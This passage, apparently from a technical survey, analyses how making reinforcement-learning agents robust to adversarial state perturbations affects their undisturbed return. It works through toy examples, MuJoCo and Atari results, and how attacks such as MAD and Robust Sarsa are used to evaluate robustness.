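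RaC-SA takes about 19 minutes longer than SA's 2.2 hours, and RaC-Radial takes about 29 minutes longer than RADIAL plus SA. Most of the extra time goes to the rescaling. Practitioners still have to search for a good tolerance. Andam and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50%, and the strictest did not reliably produce the most robust agent. But a tolerance set as a fraction of the return has the same meaning on Hopper as on Walker2d, while a value of λ does not.

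## Whether robustness must lower nominal return

Using the weight λ assumes that nominal return and robustness compete. Whether they do depends on the decision problem, and the question would remain even with perfect training. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved two theorems that point to a conflict. Another group has since argued that in practice there is almost none. Both sides' theorems can be true together because they rest on different assumptions about which states an adversary can disguise as which others.

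### Three states and eight policies

Zhang and colleagues prove both theorems with the same three-state example, in which the best ordinary policy scores 100 points undisturbed and 0 under attack. In state 1, staying gives no points and moving to state 2 gives one. In states 2 and 3, staying gives one point and moving on (from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1) gives none. The best ordinary policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there.

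A deterministic policy assigns one action to each observed state, so there are eight such policies here. Six of them assign "stay" to some observed states and "move" to others. The adversary can show any state in place of any other, so it can always make these six take the action that earns no reward. The best ordinary policy is one of the six. The table compares its worst-case return with those of the two deterministic policies that always take the same action and the policy that tosses a coin.

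| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first theorem is that randomness can be necessary. In this example, no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-tosser from every starting state, whereas in an ordinary MDP one always would. The second theorem is that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Here, an agent following such a policy would have to match the 100 points that always staying earns from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay whenever it saw either of them. It would also have to earn something from state 1, so it would sometimes have to move when it saw state 1. But the adversary can show state 1 to the agent when it is in state 2, so the agent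 would sometimes move and its return from state 2 would fall below 100.

Neither theorem is about nominal return, and both depend on the words "from every starting state". If all three starts are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and beats the coin. A best policy also exists once we fix how likely each start is. (With finitely many states and actions, the worst-case return is a continuous function of the policy's probabilities, so it has a maximum.)

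In this example, though, robustness does lower nominal return for some starting states. The adversary can show state 1 at every step, which makes the observations useless. A policy that reacts only to the current observation therefore can't guarantee more than the best policy that ignores observations. For an agent that starts in state 1, that policy stays about 90% of the time and earns about 61 points, with or without an attack. Getting the best guarantee therefore lowers this agent's nominal return from 100 points to about 61. An agent that starts in state 2 loses nothing, because it earns 100 by always staying.

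### One decision with a safe option

A single decision is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose two states are equally likely, and each has its own right action, which pays 1 there and 0 in the other state. A third, safe action pays 0.6 in both. The adversary may swap the observations. An agent that follows its observation with probability q and otherwise plays safe earns

nominal return = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4q

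worst-case return = q · 0 + (1 − q) · 0.6 = 0.6 − 0.6q.

At q = 1 the agent earns 1 undisturbed and 0 under attack, and at q = 0 it earns 0.6 either way. Guessing between the two risky actions doesn't help, because a guess earns 0.5 on average, less than the safe action. No training method can avoid the tradeoff in these two equations, where each 0.3-point gain in guaranteed return lowers nominal return by 0.2 points. If the adversary swaps the observations in a fraction p of cases, the average return is 0.6 + (0.4 − p)q, so the agent should follow its observation if p is below 0.4 and take the safe action if p is above 0.4.

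The conflict disappears if the adversary can't swap the two states. More generally, if the adversary's budget only allows it to replace a state with one that has the same best action, the best action for the state the agent observes is also the best action for the true state. The ordinary optimal policy therefore loses nothing under attack, and no other policy can have a higher worst-case return because none has a higher nominal return.

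In an intermediate case, a sensor reads exactly 0 in one state and exactly 1 in the other, and the adversary can shift the reading by up to 0.7. The adversary can make both states read 0.5, so no policy can guarantee a return above 0.6, but it can't turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. An agent that trusts readings of exactly 0 or 1 and plays safe on anything else earns 1 without an attack and at least 0.6 under one, so it achieves the best guarantee without lowering its nominal return. Robustness lowers nominal return when the adversary can make a false observation look like a genuine one.

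In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) point out that bounded noise on every pixel of an Atari game mostly produces images that the game could never show. They train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to turn such images back into valid ones before the agent acts. If that works, the agent loses little information to the attack.

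### The consistency assumption

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, build their case on the condition that removed the conflict above. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with no attack. Their consistency assumption is that for every state s and every s′ in B(s),

the set of actions that maximize Q*(s′, ·) = the set of actions that maximize Q*(s, ·).

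One paper studies problems with a continuous, bounded set of states and a finite set of actions. It proves that, under its assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy from every starting state, and that the policy doesn't need to be random. It concludes that making an agent more robust need not lower its nominal return.

They defend the assumption with a theorem and an experiment. They prove that every exception lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* is discontinuous, and argue that such states are rare in complex tasks. On four Atari games with ε = 1/255, their agents earned nearly the same return with and without a PGD attack throughout training, which they take as confirmation.

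Matching returns are weak evidence here. The coin-tosser also earns the same with and without an attack, and it pays heavily for that. In their own comparison, an SA-DQN agent scored 30.0 on Freeway both undisturbed and under PGD, while the vanilla agent scored 33.9 undisturbed. To support the claim, an agent has to keep its return under attack and also earn as much as the best ordinary agent. (Their agents do score well on both counts in these games, though against PGD and one other gradient attack only.)

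In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace their earlier assumption with a restriction on the adversary. Their "intrinsic" adversary may show only those states in B(s) that have the same best actions as s, so the earlier result holds by construction. They also say that the difference from an ordinary SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments and that their model applies wherever the SA-MDP does. The three-state example contradicts the second claim. An intrinsic adversary could only swap states 2 and 3, so the ordinary optimal policy would keep its 100 points, whereas the SA-MDP adversary takes all of them.

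### Where the assumption fails

If the state is a position between 0 and 1, and the agent should go left below 0.5 and right above it, an adversary with ε = 0.05 can make any position between 0.45 and 0.55 look as if it were on the other side. Moving the boundary doesn't help. If we can get from any state to any other in steps no longer than ε, and no such step changes the best action, then the best action is the same everywhere and the agent doesn't need its observations. In a task where observations matter, the assumption that states within ε of each other share a best action can therefore hold only if the states fall into groups more than ε apart.

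Atari with a budget of 1/255 may come close to this. Moving a ball by one pixel usually changes the brightness of some pixels by much more than 1/255, so an attacker can rarely turn one genuine frame into another that needs a different move. In MuJoCo, by contrast, joint angles vary continuously and the best force usually varies with them, so even neighboring states seldom have exactly the same best action. The 2025 paper includes MuJoCo experiments, but its theorems assume a finite set of actions.

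Exceptions are also usually less rare than Li and colleagues claim. They put the exceptions' volume at roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of coordinates in the state, which would be right if ties occurred only at isolated points. But two regions with different best actions usually meet along a surface, and the band within ε of a surface has a volume proportional to ε. In a unit cube with 17 coordinates and ε = 0.05, a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the axes puts 10% of the cube in that band, while ε¹⁷ is about 10⁻²². Volume is also the wrong measure of rarity, because an agent may spend much of its time near a boundary and an adversary can steer it there.

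A better defense of the optimistic view is that mistakes near a tie are cheap. Suppose Q* changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. An agent in s sees s′ and takes the action a′ that is best there. The values of a′ and of the truly best action each differ by at most Lε between s and s′, and at s′ the action a′ is at least as good, so at s it is worse by at most 2Lε. Over a whole run, the ordinary optimal policy then loses at most

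2Lε / (1 − γ).

If values change slowly from state to state, an adversary with a small budget can do only limited harm. Next to a cliff or a trap, L is large and the bound guarantees little. The division by 1 − γ also matters because losses add up over time. In the three-state example, each wrong action loses just 1 point out of 100, but an adversary that causes one at every step removes all 100.

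### Why ordinary training can miss a robust optimum

The ordinary optimal policy may be robust on Atari, yet the vanilla DQN loses every game of Pong under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to how training measures error. A network's estimate Q is never exactly Q*, and ordinary training keeps the error small only on average, so it can still be large in very small regions.

Suppose again that positions run from 0 to 1, and that the network picks the wrong action only in ten intervals, each 0.0001 wide, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. These intervals cover 0.1% of positions, so the nominal return barely drops. But every position lies within 0.05 of one of them, so an adversary with ε = 0.05 can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that in some MDPs, functions with this weakness exist however small the average error is, and that the same holds for any other Lᵖ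 error with finite p. If the largest error (the L^∞ norm) is small enough instead, the vulnerable states in their example shrink to a set of size about 2ε. This set is the band around the boundary, where their consistency assumption fails.

Q* is unknown for Atari games, so training instead reduces the Bellman error, the mismatch between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Li and colleagues show that a small maximum Bellman error keeps the maximum error in Q small, but a small average Bellman error may not. Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, searches B(s) for the false observation at which the network's estimate is furthest from its training target, then reduces that error. It gives more weight to the transitions where the error is largest.

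They compared agents trained on three versions of the Bellman error. The figures are average returns, first undisturbed and then under PGD at 1/255.

| Game | Average error (L¹) | Squared error (L²) | Approximate maximum (L^∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 |
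| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

The pattern mostly fits the theory. The exception is the L² agent on Freeway, which kept its score under attack but had a low score to begin with. It may have learned to ignore most of the screen.

Another of their experiments suggests that the search over false observations matters more than the emphasis on the worst transitions. When they kept the search but averaged over all the transitions in a batch, the RoadRunner agent still earned 40,890 undisturbed and 36,760 under PGD. When they trained only on the worst transition in each batch, which is closer to a true maximum, it earned 25,160 undisturbed and 24,540 under PGD. The experiments support reducing the largest error near each visited state, which is also the aim of SA and RADIAL, though their methods differ, but they don't show that training has to target the maximum over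 all states.

### A fragile policy without a neural network

Approximation error can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 gridworld agent in Zhang and colleagues has no neural network and is fragile all the same. Reaching the target pays 1 and ends the game, while each visit to a trap costs 1 and the game goes on. Undisturbed, the agent goes straight to the target. Under attack it keeps returning to a trap, so its total reward falls without limit. (At their discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return can't go below −10.)

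The consistency assumption fails here. A chain of neighboring squares connects the whole grid, so the assumption would require the same best move on every square. The mistakes are also serious, because the adversary can cause them right next to a trap.

The policy with eight memory states recovered most of the lost return, earning close to the full reward under the same attack. However, the solver found this policy using an exact model of the adversary's behavior, and Zhang and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the policy. The result shows that memory can defeat one known attack, but the policy's worst-case return may be much lower.

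Sun and Zheng describe how memory helps in general. The agent keeps a set of states it might be in. After each action, it replaces the set with the states it could have reached, and after each observation, it removes those that could not have produced that observation. Suppose an adversary can misreport the agent's square in a corridor by up to one. The agent sees 5, so it is on 4, 5 or 6. It steps right, which puts it on 5, 6 or 7. If it now sees 8, which is possible only from 7, 8 or 9, it must be on 7.

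A careful adversary would show 6 instead and leave all three squares possible. Because the agent remembers past observations, the adversary must keep its false observations consistent with each other, but the agent still can't always identify the true state. If the agent updates its set of possible states exactly, the set always contains the true state. For large tasks, Sun and Zheng approximate the set with a recurrent network trained on random attacks. They leave open whether an attacker could manipulate the agent's belief.

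In the three-state example, an agent with memory can be robust without losing any nominal return. If it knows it starts in state 1, it can move once and then stay forever. It collects all 100 points without using its observations, so false observations can't lower its return. The limit of 61 points applies only to agents that can't remember whether they have already moved.

### Three sources of cost

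A robust agent can lose nominal return because the attack hides information, because its training objective is too cautious, or because training doesn't reach the best policy for that objective. Four nominal returns separate these causes:

- J* is the highest that any policy can earn.
- J_R is the highest among policies that meet a chosen robustness requirement.
- J_O is what the agent would earn if it optimized its training objective perfectly.
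- J_T is what the trained agent earns.

The total loss is then

J* − J_T = (J* − J_R) + (J_R − J_O) + (J_O − J_T).

In the two-state example, J* is 1. If we require a worst-case return of at least 0.3, the best choice is q = 0.5, which gives J_R = 0.8. Maximizing only worst-case return gives q = 0 and J_O = 0.6. If the trained network also makes a few mistakes and earns 0.55, the loss of 0.45 consists of 0.2 for lost information, 0.2 for excess caution and 0.05 for imperfect optimization.

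For a fixed attack budget and kind of policy, no training method can recover the return lost because of missing information. Giving the policy memory can reduce this loss, as can adding a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Excess caution comes from the objective. The SA penalty discourages any large change in action, even a harmless one. Suppose a drone has to pass a pillar with a single steering command. When the pillar is dead ahead, hard left and hard right are both safe, so a policy that switches between them at the midline is robust there. A smooth policy has to change gradually from left to right, so at some point it steers straight ahead and hits the pillar. Sun and Zheng call SA-style regularization "overly conservative" for a different reason: it protects against every state in the budget, including those that earlier observations have ruled out. Their own pessimistic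 agent has a similar problem. It picks the action with the best worst-case value over all states within ε of what it observes, so under attack the state it guards against can be up to 2ε from the true one.

Li and colleagues also blame the objectives, arguing that the robustness loss conflicts with the ordinary loss. This is how they explain why nominal return tended to decline in their training runs for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN on BankHeist and for RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner. Their explanation is plausible, but unstable optimization could produce the same curves.

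Optimization is imperfect, so a vanilla agent usually falls short of J* too. A robustness penalty may happen to make training more stable, and a robust agent can then earn a higher return than the vanilla agent even without an attack, as SA-PPO did on Humanoid. This doesn't contradict any theorem about an unavoidable loss of return.

Experiments compare a robust agent with a vanilla agent rather than with J*, so the measured difference is the sum of all three costs minus the vanilla agent's own shortfall. For most MuJoCo and Atari tasks, nobody knows J* or J_R, so these parts can't be separated. Pong is an exception because its maximum score is known to be 21. The DQN that earned 21 with every action certified lost no nominal return by being robust at ε = 1/255.

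## How much nominal return robust agents lose in experiments

The percentages below are differences in nominal return between a robust agent and the vanilla agent in the same comparison. A minus sign means the robust agent gets a lower return when nobody attacks it.

### Simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues produced the fullest set of figures in 2021, when they tested ATLA on four MuJoCo tasks. The 2022 WocaR-RL experiments repeated their vanilla figures and added RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, so one table can hold both sets.

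| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO (points) | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| SA-PPO | +17% | 0% | −49% | −25% |
| Adversarial training, critic attack | −13% | −9% | −26% | −39% |
| ATLA | −19% | −30% | −24% | −14% |
| ATLA with LSTM | +10% | −12% | −19% | −1% |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | +4% | −14% | −13% | −6% |
| RADIAL-PPO | +18% | +17% | −34% | −11% |
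| WocaR-PPO | +14% | −7% | −15% | −2% |

The task seems to matter at least as much as the method. On HalfCheetah, all seven robust agents have lower nominal return than the vanilla agent, by 13% to 49%, while on Hopper five of the seven have higher return. Each column uses a single vanilla agent as its baseline, so an unusually good or bad one would shift the whole column.

SA-PPO's loss on HalfCheetah is the largest in the table, and much of it bought no measurable robustness. WocaR-PPO earned 6,032 points there undisturbed and 4,269 under the most damaging attack tried on it. SA-PPO earned 3,632 and 2,512. WocaR-PPO was ahead on both counts, so the task itself didn't force SA-PPO to give up those 2,400 points of nominal return. (WocaR-PPO has a recurrent network and SA-PPO doesn't, so an agent without memory might not be able to recover all of them.)

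The SA penalty affected nominal return very differently in ATLA than in SA-PPO. Adding it to ATLA's LSTM agent raised nominal return on HalfCheetah from 5,766 to 6,157 but lowered it by 2% to 6% on the other three tasks. The difference may come from how each agent computed the penalty. SA-PPO used convex relaxation, which can make the penalty too strict, while the ATLA agent used two steps of gradient search. But the agents also differed in their networks, training data and training length, and the 2021 comparison did not include an SA-PPO agent trained with gradient search, which would separate these causes.

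### Atari games

The losses are smaller on Atari, where the robust agents train against an attack budget of 1/255. The rows for adversarial training and SA-DQN come from the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues. For adversarial training, they attacked the agent on half of its training frames. The other rows come from the WocaR-RL experiments.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
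|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN (points) | 21 | 34.0 | 1,308 | 45,527 |
| Adversarial training | −52% | −25% | −14% | −50% |
| SA-DQN | 0% | −12% | −6% | −2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0% | −3% | −10% | −2% |
| WocaR-DQN | 0% | −8% | −7% | −3% |

Apart from adversarial training, no method loses more than 12%. The RoadRunner differences are too small to interpret, because the vanilla agent's score there has a standard deviation of about 4,900 points across episodes. Li and colleagues' CAR-DQN agents did slightly better, losing 2% on Freeway and nothing on the other three games compared with agents trained on the average error.

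These small losses fit the earlier argument that a budget of 1/255 rarely lets an attacker turn one genuine frame into another, but they don't show that robust agents lose little return on images in general. The loss also depends on the training algorithm. With A2C, which trains a policy network directly as PPO does, nominal return on BankHeist fell by 16% with the SA penalty and 11% with WocaR-RL.

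SA-DQN's nominal return also depends on how it searches for the worst observation, but neither search method is consistently better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Freeway, agents trained with a gradient search lost almost nothing (33.9 points), while those trained with convex relaxation lost 12% (30.0). On RoadRunner, the gradient search scored lower, with 34,032 points against 44,638 for convex relaxation.

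### How the loss grows with the emphasis on robustness

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments with naive adversarial training are the simplest example of how the loss of nominal return grows. The table gives the nominal returns they measured for each share of training steps under the critic attack.

| Task and algorithm | No attack in training | Half of steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 1,522 | 1,082 |
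| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 1,818 | 462 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 2,694 | 973 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

(The paper's summary table repeats the vanilla DDPG returns in the column for half of steps. The figures here come from its full results.)

Losing nominal return did not make these agents robust. The DDPG agent that was attacked at every step of its Hopper training earned 24 points under the strongest attack, while the vanilla agent earned 606. The PPO agents lost 95% or more because they had hardly learned the tasks. An agent that learned the task and also resisted attack might lose far less.

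Adversarial training with the critic attack gave much better results a year later. The Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues trained this way in 2021 earned 2,755 points, a loss of 13%. Their Walker2d agent earned 4,058, while the 2020 agents had scored below zero on that task. The task, the algorithm and the kind of attack had stayed the same, so details of implementation and tuning can change the apparent loss from 13% to 95%. I would not quote either number as the loss caused by adversarial training.

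For regularized training, the clearest evidence is a sweep of SA-PPO's regularization weight on Hopper. Vanilla PPO earned 3,167 points. SA-PPO earned 3,705 (17% more) at a weight of 0.03, the one Zhang and colleagues selected, and 1,436 (55% less than vanilla PPO) at a weight of 1. The loss therefore doesn't grow steadily from zero as the weight increases, and training one agent at one weight gives little information about returns at other weights.

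The WocaR-RL experiments varied the weight on the worst-attack critic instead, using 40 values between 0 and 1 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Higher weights raised the lowest return under attack and reduced the nominal return. The WocaR-PPO agents in the first table used a weight of 0.8 on those three tasks and 0.5 on Ant. The lower weight may partly explain their loss of only 2% on Ant, though the task also differs.

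### Why some robust agents earn more

The largest gains in nominal return come from the 2020 experiments. The figures below are for the SA penalty with convex relaxation.

| Task and algorithm | Vanilla | With SA penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 4,540 | +143% |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 2,254 | +52% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 6,401 | +21% |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 3,704 | +17% |
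| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,487 | −3% |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 3,128 | −5% |

With gradient search in place of convex relaxation, the Humanoid agent reached 6,624 points, a gain of 26%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps on tasks with many state variables, which are harder to learn. Humanoid has 376 and Ant has 111. But the number of variables predicts the gains poorly. With PPO, the same penalty reduced return on Ant by 25%. Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 variables, yet SA-PPO's return was unchanged on one and fell by half on the other. SA-PPO also improved return on Hopper, which has only 11 variables.

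How well the vanilla agent performs is a better predictor of whether the penalty helps or hurts. On Walker2d, vanilla DDPG earned 1,870 points while vanilla PPO earned 4,620, and the penalty raised DDPG only to about vanilla PPO's level. On Hopper, where vanilla DDPG was slightly ahead of vanilla PPO, the penalty lowered DDPG's return. On Ant, the penalty likewise helped a DDPG agent that earned 1,487 and hurt a PPO agent that earned 5,687, though the budgets differed slightly (0.2 for DDPG and 0.15 for PPO).

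On Humanoid, a weak baseline would have exaggerated SA-PPO's gain. Vanilla PPO earned only about 2,000 points with the published settings that Zhang and colleagues started from, but about 5,000 after they searched for better learning rates. SA-PPO earned a similarly high return under both settings. Its penalty would have seemed to triple the agent's return over the original baseline, but it adds about a quarter over the tuned one. More tuning might shrink the gain further. Still, an algorithm that works at more than one learning rate saves its users some searching, which is a real benefit.

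Luck probably doesn't explain the Humanoid result, because Zhang and colleagues trained vanilla PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times each, and SA-PPO consistently earned higher returns. On Hopper and Walker2d, they report only that the repeated runs showed almost no drop in return. The single Hopper agent in their main table gained 17%, so chance may account for some of that gain. Repeated runs can't rule out a poorly tuned baseline, however, because every run uses the same settings.

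Smoother policies may also help by preventing falls. A Hopper or Humanoid episode ends when the robot falls, and in the standard Humanoid task the robot earns 5 points for every step it stays up, so an early fall loses many points. The standard deviation between episodes dropped from 542 points for the vanilla Hopper agent to 2 for SA-PPO, and from 1,074 to 26 on Humanoid with gradient search. A few bad episodes seem to have lowered the vanilla averages. On HalfCheetah, a fall doesn't end the episode and the reward comes from running fast. The vanilla agent's scores varied by only 98 points around 7,117, so there was little variation to remove, and a penalty on abrupt changes of action could easily slow the robot down.

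This explanation is my own interpretation of the numbers, and the Ant results don't fit it well. SA-PPO halved the variation between episodes in Ant but still lost a quarter of the return. Counting falls, or comparing speeds in episodes without falls, would test the explanation directly.

### Memory and training time in the comparison

A fair baseline should differ from the robust agent only in the robustness method. The vanilla agent in the first table is not a fair baseline for the two best ATLA agents, because they have an LSTM and it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also trained vanilla PPO agents with an LSTM, and using these as the baseline changes the result for ATLA with the SA penalty.

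| Baseline | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO without memory | +4% | −14% | −13% | −6% |
| Vanilla PPO with LSTM | +8% | +38% | +10% | −6% |

The robust agent earns a higher nominal return than the recurrent baseline on three of the four tasks. This comparison, in the second row, shows what ATLA does to a given network. The first row is more relevant to someone who could deploy any vanilla agent, because the simpler network is the better choice on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

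But the second row's comparison is uneven, because on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah ATLA trained for 5 million steps and both vanilla agents for 2 million. (If the 5 million include the adversary's batches, the ATLA agent itself learned from about half of them.) Zhang and colleagues say that longer training might slightly improve the vanilla agents' nominal return. On Ant, all agents trained for 10 million steps, and it is the only task where ATLA's nominal return is lower than both vanilla agents'.

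The WocaR-RL experiments show how much training time can affect nominal return. RADIAL-PPO was tested after 4 million steps and after 2 million, the number that vanilla PPO had. On Walker2d, its nominal return was 5,251 after the longer training, 17% above vanilla PPO, and 2,143 after the shorter, 52% below. When training for ATLA with the SA penalty was cut to 2 million steps, its return fell from 14% below vanilla PPO to 40% below on Walker2d, and from 13% below to 32% below on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the shorter training made almost no difference to either method.

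A robust agent gives up some return after training, and it also needs more experience to train. The extra experience mostly adds computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot, 2 million extra steps could be a bigger drawback than the lost return.

### Tuning, selection and the final score

Researchers rarely tune every agent with the same effort. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO with PPO settings that others had optimized for vanilla agents, and adjusted only the weight on the penalty. This favors the vanilla agent, and SA-PPO might lose less return with a learning rate chosen for it. In other experiments, the robust agent got the extra tuning. On RoadRunner, for example, Zhang and colleagues changed how often SA-DQN updates its target network (the slowly changing copy that supplies its training targets) because this improved convergence.

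They also trained their Atari agents for 6 million frames, while most DQN papers use 20 million, so they warn that their nominal scores may be lower than published ones. If vanilla agents would gain more from another 14 million frames than robust agents would, the true losses are larger than the Atari table shows.

The way researchers choose the weight probably increases the measured loss. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 SA-PPO agents at each weight and kept the weight whose median agent had the highest return under attack, without considering nominal return. Suppose one weight gives 6,000 points undisturbed and 2,900 under attack, and another gives 3,600 and 3,000. Researchers using this method would choose the second, losing 2,400 points of nominal return to gain 100 under attack. Most users would choose the first. Something like this may have happened on HalfCheetah, but the paper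 reports the sweep only for Hopper.

After choosing the weight, the researchers ranked the 21 agents by their lowest return under four attacks and reported the one in the middle. The table gives that agent's nominal return, which may not be the median nominal return. For example, if three agents have nominal returns of 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 and attacked returns of 900, 1,100 and 1,000, respectively, the agent with the median attacked return has a nominal return of 3,000, but the median nominal return is 4,000. Selecting the agent this way makes the measured loss noisier but doesn't obviously bias it in one direction.

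Reporting only the best run would overstate a method's nominal return. If the nominal returns of 21 runs follow a bell curve around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the best run will earn about 5,950 on average. Comparing the best robust run with the median vanilla run would then show a 19% gain even if the robust method had no effect on return. The 2021 ATLA experiments and the 2022 WocaR-RL experiments avoided this by reporting agents with middling performance, which WocaR-RL chose from 30 runs.

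The measured loss is uncertain even for a well-chosen agent. The 2020 and 2021 results seem to include the same SA-PPO agent for Walker2d, since its average return of 4,487 and its standard deviation are identical in both. It shows a 3% loss in the first paper and no loss in the second, because the vanilla agent scored 4,620 in the first and 4,472 in the second. The result also depends on when training stops. Zhang and colleagues tested their Hopper agent (ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty) at five points during training, and its nominal returns were 3,440, 1,161, 3,013, 3,569 and 3,291. If training had stopped at the fourth test, the agent's gain over vanilla PPO would have been 13% instead of 4%.

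With 50 test episodes and the reported spread in scores, the 124-point gap between that final agent and vanilla PPO has a standard error of about 114 points, so we can't tell which of the two agents is better, let alone which method. SA-PPO's gap of 538 points on the same task is about seven standard errors, which is enough to rank those two agents but not the methods. Showing how a method usually performs requires more training runs, because more test episodes only make the measurement of a single agent more precise.

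Finally, the tester can either sample each action from a PPO policy's normal distribution, as in training, or always take the mean, which removes the randomness the agent needed for exploration. This choice can favor one method over another if their distributions have different widths. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave their ATLA agents on Hopper a bonus for acting randomly, because learning against an adversary takes more exploration, and gave the vanilla agent none. If the bonus left ATLA with a wider distribution, sampling would lower its nominal return more than the vanilla agent's, and leftover exploration would account for some of the loss that appeared to come from robustness.

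## How learned attacks find an agent's weaknesses

Running an agent is enough to measure its nominal return, but measuring its attacked return also takes an attacker, and a weak attacker makes almost any agent look robust. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues attacked a vanilla PPO agent on HalfCheetah in six ways, each with a budget of ε = 0.15 on normalized readings. The table gives the agent's average return over 50 episodes under each attack.

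| Attack | What the attacker uses | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7,117 | |
| Critic attack | Value network from training | 5,761 | 19% |
| Random noise | Nothing but the budget | 5,486 | 23% |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Policy's weights | 1,836 | 74% |
| Snooping | Record of what the agent saw and did | 1,637 | 77% |
| Robust Sarsa | Policy's weights, rewards from undisturbed episodes | 489 | 93% |
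| Learned adversary | True states and rewards from attacked episodes | −660 | 109% |

Every row in the table has the same agent and budget, so a tester who stopped at the critic attack would have reported a 19% loss for an agent that can lose everything. The strongest attacker needs a great deal of practice on the agent but never reads the policy's weights, so inside knowledge doesn't explain the ranking.

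### Attacks that treat each step separately

Random noise adds a uniformly distributed error to every reading. It serves as a baseline because random errors in 17 readings seldom combine to push the action far in one direction. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation between episodes rose from 98 points to 1,378, which suggests that the noise had little effect in most episodes but a large effect in some. The gap between random noise and the critic attack is about 1.4 standard errors, so their order in the table may be due to chance.

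The critic attack uses a critic, a network that estimates future return. In an algorithm such as DDPG, the critic estimates Q(s, a), the return after action a in state s. The attacker starts from the true state s and moves the false observation ŝ in small gradient steps that lower

Q(s, π(ŝ)),

staying inside the budget. Only ŝ moves. The state in the first position stays fixed because the environment responds from the true state. An earlier version of the attack let both move, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that correcting this made it more successful.

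Even the corrected attack depends on the critic's gradient, which gives the attacker no useful direction if the critic is inaccurate or nearly flat around the current action. The problem is worse with PPO because its critic evaluates only states, so the observation the attacker finds may not lead the agent to a harmful action.

MAD doesn't use a critic. The attacker searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's intended action. It measures that change the same way as SA-PPO's training penalty and uses the same noisy gradient search, SGLD. The attack requires access to the policy's weights, but it needs no rewards or training. Its weakness is that a small change in action at a critical moment may do more harm than a large change at another time.

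Hiding the weights doesn't necessarily stop MAD. In the snooping attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues proposed in 2019, the attacker records what the agent sees and does, trains a network to imitate it, and uses that network to compute perturbations. Zhang and colleagues trained an imitator on 100 recorded episodes and ran MAD on it. This did as much damage as running MAD on the real policy in HalfCheetah, but much less in Ant, where the agent scored 3,668 points instead of 1,759.

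### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa repairs the critic attack by training a new critic for the attack alone. The attacker runs the finished agent, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits a network Q to them by minimizing

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first term is Sarsa, a standard method for estimating the value of a fixed policy from the state, action, reward, next state and next action. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. After training, the attacker lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)) by gradient steps, as in the critic attack. These steps require the policy's weights.

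The penalty addresses a problem that attackers share with defenders, which is that small changes to a network's input can fool it. A critic trained by Sarsa alone can have narrow dips in its estimates, where it gives a very low value to an action almost identical to one the agent normally takes. Gradient steps lead the attacker into such a dip. The agent then takes a harmless action that the critic wrongly rates as terrible, so the attacker has found an adversarial example for the critic instead of one for the agent.

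In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with the penalty (Robust Sarsa) and without it (plain Sarsa) on eight vanilla agents, and the penalty clearly strengthened the attack on five. A DDPG agent that balances a pendulum kept its full 1,000 points against plain Sarsa but fell to 92 against Robust Sarsa. The Hopper PPO agent fell to 2,757 points without the penalty and to 779 with it. On Humanoid, plain Sarsa was stronger, reducing the agent's score to 716 points, compared with 1,036 under Robust Sarsa. In the 2021 experiments, 30 critics with different settings were trained against each agent, and the result from the most damaging one was reported.

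### Attacking a fixed agent is a decision process

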